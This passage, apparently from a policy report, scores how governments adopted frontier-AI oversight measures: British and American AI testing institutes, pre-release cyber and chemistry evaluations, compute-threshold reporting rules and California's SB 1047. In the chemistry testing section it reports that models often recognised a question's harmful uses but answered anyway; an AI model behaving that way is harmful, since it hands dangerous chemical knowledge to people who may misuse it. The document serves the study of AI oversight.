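In an invented example, a country's president signs an order in March 2024 requiring AI developers to report their emergency shutdown drills to the government every year. The order takes effect that summer. A new president revokes it in February 2025 without replacing it. In April 2026 the commerce ministry invites developers to submit the same reports voluntarily, and a few do.

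| Scoring date | Situation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | Executive order in force | 2 |
| 31 December 2025 | Order revoked, no replacement | 0 |
| 5 December 2026 | Voluntary scheme | 1 |

A researcher who checked at the end of 2024 would report that the government had adopted the measure. Using the same method, the researcher would report a failure a year later and a partial success in 2026. If rival plans had agreed on shutdown drills, their agreement would seem to predict adoption well on one of these dates and badly on another.

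The measure counts as reversed because it scored lower at a later date than at an earlier one. The label is needed because scores alone can miss a reversal, so it also applies when a government withdraws a measure between two scoring dates. If the president had signed the order in February 2025 and revoked it that November, for example, the scores would be 0, 0 and 1, and would not show that the rule had ever existed. The label also covers mild cases, such as a bill that dies and falls from 1 to 0, so it needs the scores next to it.

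Every case history ends with a line of scores by jurisdiction and date, such as "Country A: 2 / 0 / 1, reversed". Two rules keep these scores comparable. First, a diluted version of a measure is scored as it stands, with the original demand noted beside it. In this example, the line would add "original demand: compulsory yearly reports; since 2026: voluntary". Second, a question mark replaces the number where the official record is unclear, because a zero should mean that someone looked and found nothing. Schwab and colleagues draw the same distinction, between a "confirmed absence" after a completed search and "coverage uncertain".

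### What databases of AI law record

The best-known tool for counting AI laws is AGORA, which researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in July 2024. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues describe it in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*. It collects laws, standards and similar documents that directly and substantively address AI, and annotators mark each one with any of 77 codes, such as "evaluation" or "bias". To check consistency, two separate pairs of annotators coded the same 21 documents. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.83 but was only 0.43 for the worst code. The statistic used is designed for lopsided data, which depresses Cohen's kappa.

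AGORA is useful for finding documents but much less useful for following a measure over time. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* lists three statuses, "Proposed", "Enacted" and "Defunct", and "Enacted" includes texts that have yet to take effect. Each record has only the latest status and its date, plus the date of proposal. A bill that expired and an order that a president revoked presumably both end up as "Defunct". The made-up order would be a defunct document and the voluntary scheme a separate enacted one, with no field to connect them. The observatory publishes numbered versions of the dataset, so a researcher could recover earlier statuses from old releases. Its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) dates version 1.30.0 to 16 June 2026.

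The status field matters because a measure can appear in a bill that never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort AGORA's documents and found that 43% of the binding-law texts were enacted, 46% were defunct and the rest were proposed. Most of these documents are from the US federal government, so the proportions can't be generalized to the world.

The number of adopted measures also depends on the unit counted. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* finds 147 documents in laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, but 111 are pieces of annual defence acts and the other 36 come from just 19 laws. A chart of documents per year would mostly show how many AI sections Congress put into each year's defence act. Several of those sections only order a pilot programme or a draft policy inside the military.

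AGORA also leaves out general laws by design, though some of them cover AI companies. For example, a statute that protects all whistleblowers might protect an engineer at an AI company without mentioning AI. AGORA omits unwritten practice too, including anything officials and companies agree on by phone.

Other trackers fill some of these gaps. The OECD's policy navigator records policies' start and end years and whether they are binding. Digital Policy Alert logs individual events and separates implemented policies from unimplemented ones. Schwab and colleagues point out that such inventories often omit which duties a text imposes, on whom, and with what legal force, the details that distinguish a diluted measure from the original.

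### What policy-diffusion studies record

Political scientists have studied how laws spread between governments since the 1960s, and most of them count only the first adoption. *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* (Mallinson and Jansa, 2025) describes the usual method, event history analysis. The data has one row per state per year. The outcome is 0 until the state adopts the policy and 1 in the year it does, after which the state leaves the data. A statistical model then estimates what raises the chance of adoption in a given year, such as adoption by a neighbouring state or which party is in power.

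Under this method the made-up measure counts as a success in 2024, whatever happens afterwards. That simplification was reasonable for the laws the method was built for. Boehmke and Skinner (2012) trace it to the political scientist Jack Walker, who argued in 1969 that the original decision to adopt is at least as critical as later changes. DellaVigna and Kim's main data source also omits repeals, because American states rarely rescind laws. It doesn't record proposals or the strength of a law, so a minimum wage of any size would look the same. Repeals matter far more for American AI policy, much of which began as executive orders.

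Early counts can mislead even when no government repeals a measure. One study found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when Mallinson and a co-author added later adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa mention AI laws as another emerging case, and the three scoring dates here span less than two years, so any pattern among the scores is provisional.

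Diffusion researchers have also tended to choose policies that spread. Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues (2016) tested how much this matters using all 43 national interstate compacts, which are formal agreements between American states. Twenty had ten or fewer members, and five had never taken effect because only one state had joined. When the researchers kept only the 19 compacts with at least 20 members, the apparent influence of neighbouring states more than doubled, and the apparent influence of a policy's complexity more than quadrupled. A record of AI policy that began with enacted laws and then looked for plans that had recommended them would have the same fault, so the record also needs to include measures that never scored above 0.

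## AI safety institutes and government testing of new models

Britain and the United States both announced public bodies to test frontier models in November 2023, before any of the coded plans appeared, so agreement between the plans can't explain why the institutes exist. It could help explain whether they survived changes of government, how much money and authority they got, and whether any legislature made them permanent.

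### Two institutes with unequal budgets

Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. It belongs to the science and technology ministry, and ministers could close it without asking Parliament. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023 and had covered about 30 models by the end of 2025.

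The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It followed from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also made developers report large training runs. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute kept working. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

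Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put British funding at almost six times CAISI's, with more than three times the staff. The two funding ratios roughly agree because Transformer counted $15 million for CAISI, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the AI readiness tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan.

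By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. One model can go through several evaluations, so CAISI had not necessarily tested more models than Britain.

### What happens in a pre-release test

The developer first agrees to give evaluators access, often to a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators learn little about what a model can do if it refuses every dangerous request, and attackers may find ways around the refusals later.

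They then run the model through short exercises. The British institute has 95 for cyberattacks, in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. To test whether the model can combine these skills, evaluators also have it attack a cyber range, a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

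In July 2026 the British and American bodies tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on this range after its launch but before the planned release of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result suggests only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies once someone had given it a way in.

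Chemistry is harder to test because people can ask the same question for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 ambiguous chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best reached about 67%. Models often identified a question's harmful uses but answered anyway. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

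Evaluators report what they find to the developer, who can fix problems before release. This process seems to work better in Britain than in the United States. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI.

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, wait for the results, fix a fault or publish anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency about the tests. A company that expects bad results can decline testing, though it may lose goodwill.

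### New names and narrower missions

Britain and the United States both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported. A week earlier he had promised to check whether models were safe, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

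| | Dropped | Kept | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, February 2025 | Work on bias and freedom of speech | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks | A team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images |
| United States, June 2025 | The general aim of advancing the science of AI safety | Voluntary agreements, tests of new models, guidelines | Checks on foreign models for backdoors and foreign influence; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation; American dominance of AI standards |

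The American rows are based on the mission that NIST (2024) gave the original institute and on the list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI is the same centre under its third name. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Commerce Department, *Super Intelligence*). The centre changed its name to match, but its mission hardly changed this time.

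The new American mission focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which worried security agencies long before AI did. It still fits the measure the rival plans shared, since the government is building the expertise to test frontier models. But the parts that survived the change of president were mostly those that suited national-security priorities. CAISI's survival is therefore at least as good evidence that measures last because they suit those priorities as that they last because rival plans agreed on them.

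### Other institutes and their network

The European Union has gone furthest in law. The Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024, and the AI Act, which entered into force that August, requires the Commission to develop expertise in AI through this office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that break the rules. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other matters, such as promoting AI in industry.

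Japan opened an institute in February 2024, Singapore gave the role to a university research centre that May, and South Korea and Canada followed in November. Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or roughly US$7 million a year, less than the $10 million Congress gives the American centre. France created a body in early 2025 by linking existing agencies, and China also built its counterpart from existing institutions.

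These bodies, apart from China's, formed an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members still test models together. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* covers the third round of testing, on AI agents, and lists nine participants, including Kenya and the European Commission but not the United States. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI.

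Britain now does much to hold this group together. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Technology Secretary Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners and said many countries wanted to learn from Britain's institute. None of the three has a developer on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, so they depend on the goodwill of American companies or on someone else's access to their models.

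### How testing returned in 2026

Kendall spoke three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British institute's evaluation that month confirmed that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

CAISI was in a poor position to respond. Transformer reported that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in.

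On 5 May, while Fall was still in charge, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allowed tests before release and in classified settings. Microsoft announced an agreement with Britain's institute at the same time, in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of CAISI's new agreements from its website without explanation.

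Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an executive order with stricter requirements. After industry objections, Trump abandoned it on 21 May, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. He signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies to create a classified process for testing how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The results determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose whether to give the government up to 30 days to examine a covered model before it goes to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

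Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* attributes the order's voluntary design largely to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who still had influence with Trump. Some officials had wanted mandatory tests and a longer window. Sacks and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for a clause stating that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

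Mythos explains the order better than agreement between the plans does. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* had jointly asked for government evaluation seven months earlier, without any visible effect on the White House. The order also deals almost entirely with cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos had made obvious, and contains little about loss of control or the other risks that the plans discuss. Axios' account of the negotiations mentions officials, Sacks and the technology industry, but no plan author. This omission is weak evidence by itself, since reporters mostly talk to insiders.

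The administration soon showed it could compel companies by other means. In mid-June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved some of those partners individually. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026), Jessica Ji of CSET calls the result a system of soft compliance and argues that a company can't really refuse once the White House has decided that its model threatens national security.

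CAISI had little to do with these decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but Transformer found that senior officials and business leaders with access to Trump decided the matter among themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. CAISI had no power of its own, and the US government could block models without relying on its tests.

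### What the August deadlines produced

Order 14409 set a deadline of 1 August for the benchmarking process and the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was ready. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models were classified. The framework was not classified, but the White House wouldn't publish it.

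Representatives of more than ten companies went through the text with the national cyber director's office the next day. 高 reported that afterwards it was unclear whether the text was really final, and that participants were still discussing another meeting. The administration had not put one agency or official in charge.

The framework also exempts open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). That exemption suits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had argued against early restrictions on open models. It also leaves out many of the Chinese models that worry American officials.

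The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would check their compliance. The August work produced a document and a classified process, but outsiders can't tell which models have gone through it or what happens when one performs alarmingly well.

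The White House has also become more involved with CAISI. In the spring, Lutnick invited the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to them, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Associated Press reported that critics feared officials would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to Trump might bring it more money.

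### Did CAISI stop publishing its evaluations?

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

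CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026 and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimated that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of an American model released about six months earlier. CAISI has also issued guidance on handling incidents during training and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 2027.

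As far as NIST's public list shows, only reporting on American models has stopped, and the June 2026 instruction may have changed less than the headlines suggest. Between the centre's renaming in June 2025 and June 2026, the model assessments on the list were already of Chinese models, from DeepSeek. The American reports date from the end of 2024, when the centre was still a safety institute and published joint tests with Britain.

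Plans for a halt and plans for diffusion both called for governments to learn what frontier models can do, and American officials are still learning this. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* also called for public disclosure, but the public now has to rely on the companies themselves and on Britain for information about the most capable American models.

### The bills to make CAISI permanent

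CAISI exists at the commerce secretary's discretion, so a successor could close it. The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, introduced in April 2024, would have established the original institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July, but the full Senate never voted on it. It expired at the end of that Congress, as did a similar House bill.

The House Science Committee tried again in the last week of June 2026, voting unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The bill would write the centre's duties into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members have discussed putting it in a different department, such as Energy, which has national-security experience and supercomputers. The bill would not let the centre force any company to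 submit a model.

Nobody on the committee opposed the bill, and the debate was about funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, about twice the centre's regular budget but less than a quarter of what IFP estimates it needs. Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule stops committees from authorising more than a ceiling, currently $20 million, set by the Appropriations Committee. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a larger sum but didn't want to risk the bill's progress.

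An authorisation only permits spending, so appropriators could still provide less. Obernolte's larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise the full $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. It would also override many state AI laws, which lost it the support of most Democrats. Writing CAISI into law is popular by itself but has been hard to separate from more contested questions.

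Industry opposition doesn't explain the delay. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Anthropic wants mandatory tests and a government power to block dangerous models, according to 高. Companies disagree about compulsory testing, but few seem to object to more funding for a centre that they can decline to work with. In November 2026 the centre still had the name the executive branch gave it and its $10 million, which suggests that the House bill had not become law, so it counts as stalled.

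### Scores

The measure "government builds the expertise to test frontier models" had the support of three camps only if companion documents are counted.

| Jurisdiction | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, federal | 2 | 2 | 2 | Renamed twice; bill to put it in statute stalled |
| US states | ? | ? | ? | New York's 2025 law creates an office to oversee frontier developers, but it is unclear whether it will test models |
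| European Union | 3 | 3 | 3 | AI Office, with duties under the AI Act |
| Britain | 2 | 2 | 2 | Renamed; no statute |

The American score of 2 for December 2026 is the easiest to dispute. The centre has no permanent director, a small budget and little influence on the most important decisions, but under the scoring rules a measure doesn't lose a point for weak funding or leadership. The label "reversed" doesn't apply either, because the government never withdrew the measure.

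Government access to models before release is a separate measure. Britain and the United States both score 1 on it for all three dates because companies may refuse. Anyone who accepts Ji's argument that refusal is no longer realistic could give the United States a 2 for December 2026.

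## Reporting rules triggered by training compute

The British and American testing bodies see only the models that companies choose to bring them. To learn about the rest, a government has to make developers report and decide which ones must. Most rules written since 2023 use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) above which training a model creates a legal duty.

Regulators chose compute mainly because companies can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. Companies can make this estimate because they have to reserve chips and electricity months ahead. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold based on it exempts universities and small firms. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its threshold.

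### Estimating a training run

The estimate depends on the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 at the precision developers often use for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of their top speed.

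20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is about six times the EU threshold of 10^25 and a bit over half the US threshold of 10^26. The same cluster would cross the EU threshold after about 15 days and the US threshold after about 145.

Outsiders rarely know the utilisation, which can determine whether a run crosses a threshold. At 65%, this run would exceed the American threshold too. The counting convention can also make a difference. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one step, which the Commerce Department's rule counts as two operations. A company that counted the step as one operation would report half as much compute.

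### What each rule requires

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), introduced the 10^26 threshold for training compute. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the CAISI bill, used the same number in two federal texts in 2026. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft from June. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) turns the core of that draft into a bill, which he and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July.

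| Rule | Threshold | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second | Companies developing or planning such models; owners of such clusters | Training plans, security, who holds the weights, safety-test results; location and power of clusters | Commerce Department | On an ongoing basis |
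| Commerce Department's proposed rule, September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP; clusters above 10^20 operations a second; a separate survey for biological models | Any US person or company above either line | Runs and clusters planned for the next six months, then answers to officials' questions | Commerce Department | Every quarter; answers within 30 days |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | That a model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of knowing that the model will |
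| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers | Serious safety incidents; from large developers, also summaries of risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days for incidents; summaries every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025, as amended | 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers | Serious safety incidents | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
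| *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* draft, June 2026 | 10^26 FLOP and more than $50 million in yearly revenue; extra duties above $500 million | Frontier developers | Serious safety incidents | Federal government | 15 days |
| *FRONTIER Act* bill, July 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years; more above $5 billion and $10 billion | Frontier developers | Serious safety incidents; from large developers, also registration and risk summaries | Commerce Department | 72 hours for incidents; summaries every three months |

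Under the first three rules, a government learns that a large model exists or is coming. In the state laws and the 2026 federal texts, the threshold mostly determines which companies must report accidents and publish safety documents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the federal draft with the laws of California, New York and Illinois, lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not advance notice of training.

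Lawmakers and regulators have also tied other duties to compute thresholds. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million. The chip-export rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025 also restricted exports of the weights of models trained above a compute threshold, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a threshold submit their models to the Energy Department for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

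### What happened to the American duty

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so his order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies to support national defence. In *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), Bloomberg Law expected the reporting duty to fall on companies like OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

On 26 January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning models above the compute threshold. The order required the department to collect information on training, on the ownership and protection of model weights, and on the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The law keeps the answers confidential, so the public doesn't know which companies replied or what they disclosed. The department later noted that the threshold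 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the answers probably covered plans more than finished models.

The September 2024 rule would have repeated this survey every quarter. Companies would have emailed a notice, and officials would have replied with questions. A company that gave an incomplete answer would have had 14 days to fix it. Companies that stopped training large models would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. The department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if all 15 were covered.

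Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day in office with Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House notified the Speaker of the House in a March 2025 letter, printed as *House Document 119-28* (2025).

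The Commerce Department never finished its rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed it as proposed in 2026. The department chose not to keep asking companies for information in early 2025, though it probably could have done so without Biden's order because the Defense Production Act had not changed.

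The reporting rule did not survive, which fits poorly with the idea that measures last when they serve national security. The department justified the rule almost entirely on defence grounds, saying that the military needed reliable models and that foreign adversaries might steal or misuse them. The American testing institute came from the same order and survived, but companies could refuse to work with it, whereas reporting was compulsory. Trump's Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, and it selects models by their cyber capability instead of their training compute.

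### Why the EU and California rules lasted

The obvious explanation is that both duties are in legislation, which no single leader can cancel with a signature. The *FRONTIER Act* would override parts of California's law, but Congress would have to pass it first.

Two differences limit this comparison, though. Neither the EU nor California has since elected leaders who campaigned against its rule, as Trump did against Biden's order. Their reporting duties are also lighter in one respect. The EU requires a notification and supporting information about a particular model, and California requires reports on incidents and internal risks, whereas the Commerce Department wanted a rolling six-month forecast of companies' training plans. Companies have more reason to resist disclosing their plans than to resist reporting accidents.

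Biden's reporting requirement has ended, but California used its training-compute threshold in a 2025 statute, and a Republican's federal bill later did the same. Congress hasn't restored federal reporting, even in a weaker form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee.

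The bill would also let officials get less information from companies than the abandoned rule. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary that otherwise praises the bill, points out that an incident report need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether internal use was involved, unless later regulations require more. The bill gives officials no power to investigate further, whereas the 2024 rule would have let them send companies follow-up questions and require answers within a week.

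### Do thresholds measure the right thing?

Compute is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the compute needed halved every year (an invented rate), matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in 2026, far below the American threshold and barely above the European one.

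Frontier companies tend to use such savings to train bigger models, so a fixed threshold still catches the newest ones. But it increasingly misses models that need less compute to do what frontier models did a few years earlier. This is acceptable if the government wants early warning of new capabilities, but it is a serious gap if the government is worried about a known danger, such as help with making a bioweapon. Such help is no less dangerous when it comes from a model trained with less compute. Biden's order partly dealt with this gap by setting the threshold for biological models a thousand times lower.

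Most of the laws include a way to update the compute threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new regulation, and can also classify a model below it as risky because of the model's capabilities. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it shouldn't be classified as risky. In California, a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

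The *FRONTIER Act* requires a review at least every two years, but officials could only raise the threshold. They would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower it. The Canary Institute wants to reverse this so that officials can lower the threshold. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, however, because they bring more small companies above any fixed threshold. The Commerce Department made a similar point in 2024, saying that updating the threshold might limit how many more companies it would cover.

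Another objection is that much of a model's ability now comes from computation after the initial training run. Some of this is further training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. California's law and both of Obernolte's texts count this further training toward the threshold. If the 6 × 10^25 run above were followed by 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total would cross 10^26, though neither stage would alone. The Commerce Department's rule applied to any "training run" above the threshold and didn't say whether to add separate runs together.

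None of the rules in the table counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model below the threshold can sometimes match one above it by working on a problem for longer. A test based on company size may catch a company that the compute test misses, because offering these longer runs to millions of people probably takes a great deal of money.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar gap. The larger model may already be covered, but that doesn't help if a different company does the distilling. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to close this gap by including models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million.

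Tests based on company size also have loopholes. The Canary Institute had complained that under the June draft, a rich laboratory with no revenue could train a frontier model and face no obligations. It gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up it said was worth $32 billion. The July bill removed the revenue floor for incident reports. But a company has to register only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a laboratory that spent billions without any revenue would still not have to register.

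Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act defines frontier models by what they can do rather than by training compute, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but somebody has to build and test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies. A compute threshold works better for deciding which companies to ask for information than for judging the model itself. The EU uses its threshold roughly this way, as a presumption that a company can dispute.

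### Which plans wanted a threshold

Of the coded plans, only the three in the halt camp endorse reporting large training runs to the government, and all three would also require government approval for them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold that the 20,000-chip cluster in the estimate would reach in about 35 hours.

A compute threshold can sensibly be lower for a reporting rule than for a ban, because a developer whose harmless model is caught by a reporting rule only has to do some paperwork, while under a ban it would lose the model.

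Biden's order and the EU's deal on the AI Act both date from 2023, before any of these plans appeared, so agreement between camps can't explain either reporting rule. Reporting rules had narrow support among the plans, which fits the removal of the US rule in 2025, but the Republican platform explains the removal more directly.

### Scores

The measure is "developers report large training runs to government", which only one camp endorses.

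| Jurisdiction | 31 Dec 2024 | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Dec 2026 | Notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, federal | 2 | 0 | 0 | Reversed; Commerce Department rule never finished |
| US states | 0 | 0 | 0 | California and New York require reports of incidents, not of training runs |
| European Union | 3 | 3 | 3 | Notification duty has applied since August 2025 |
| Britain | 0 | 0 | ? | Government promised rules for the most powerful models in July 2024, but had published no bill by the end of 2025 |

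A strict reader could give the federal government a 1 for 2025 and 2026, because the proposed rule still appears as pending. The score here is 0 because the order that the rule was meant to carry out no longer exists. If a committee passed the FRONTIER Act, the score would stay at 0, since the bill would register companies and not their training runs. The zeros for the states are the most open to dispute, because anyone who counts incident reports from companies above 10^26 FLOP as compute reporting would give the states a 3 for the last two dates.

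## Transparency laws for frontier AI developers

California needed two attempts to pass a law that makes frontier developers publish how they manage serious risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, so comparing them suggests what had to be dropped for the law to pass.

### SB 1047 and the veto

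SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, keep the ability to shut down every copy of a model they controlled, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026 they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. If a violation caused harm, the state attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for later violations.

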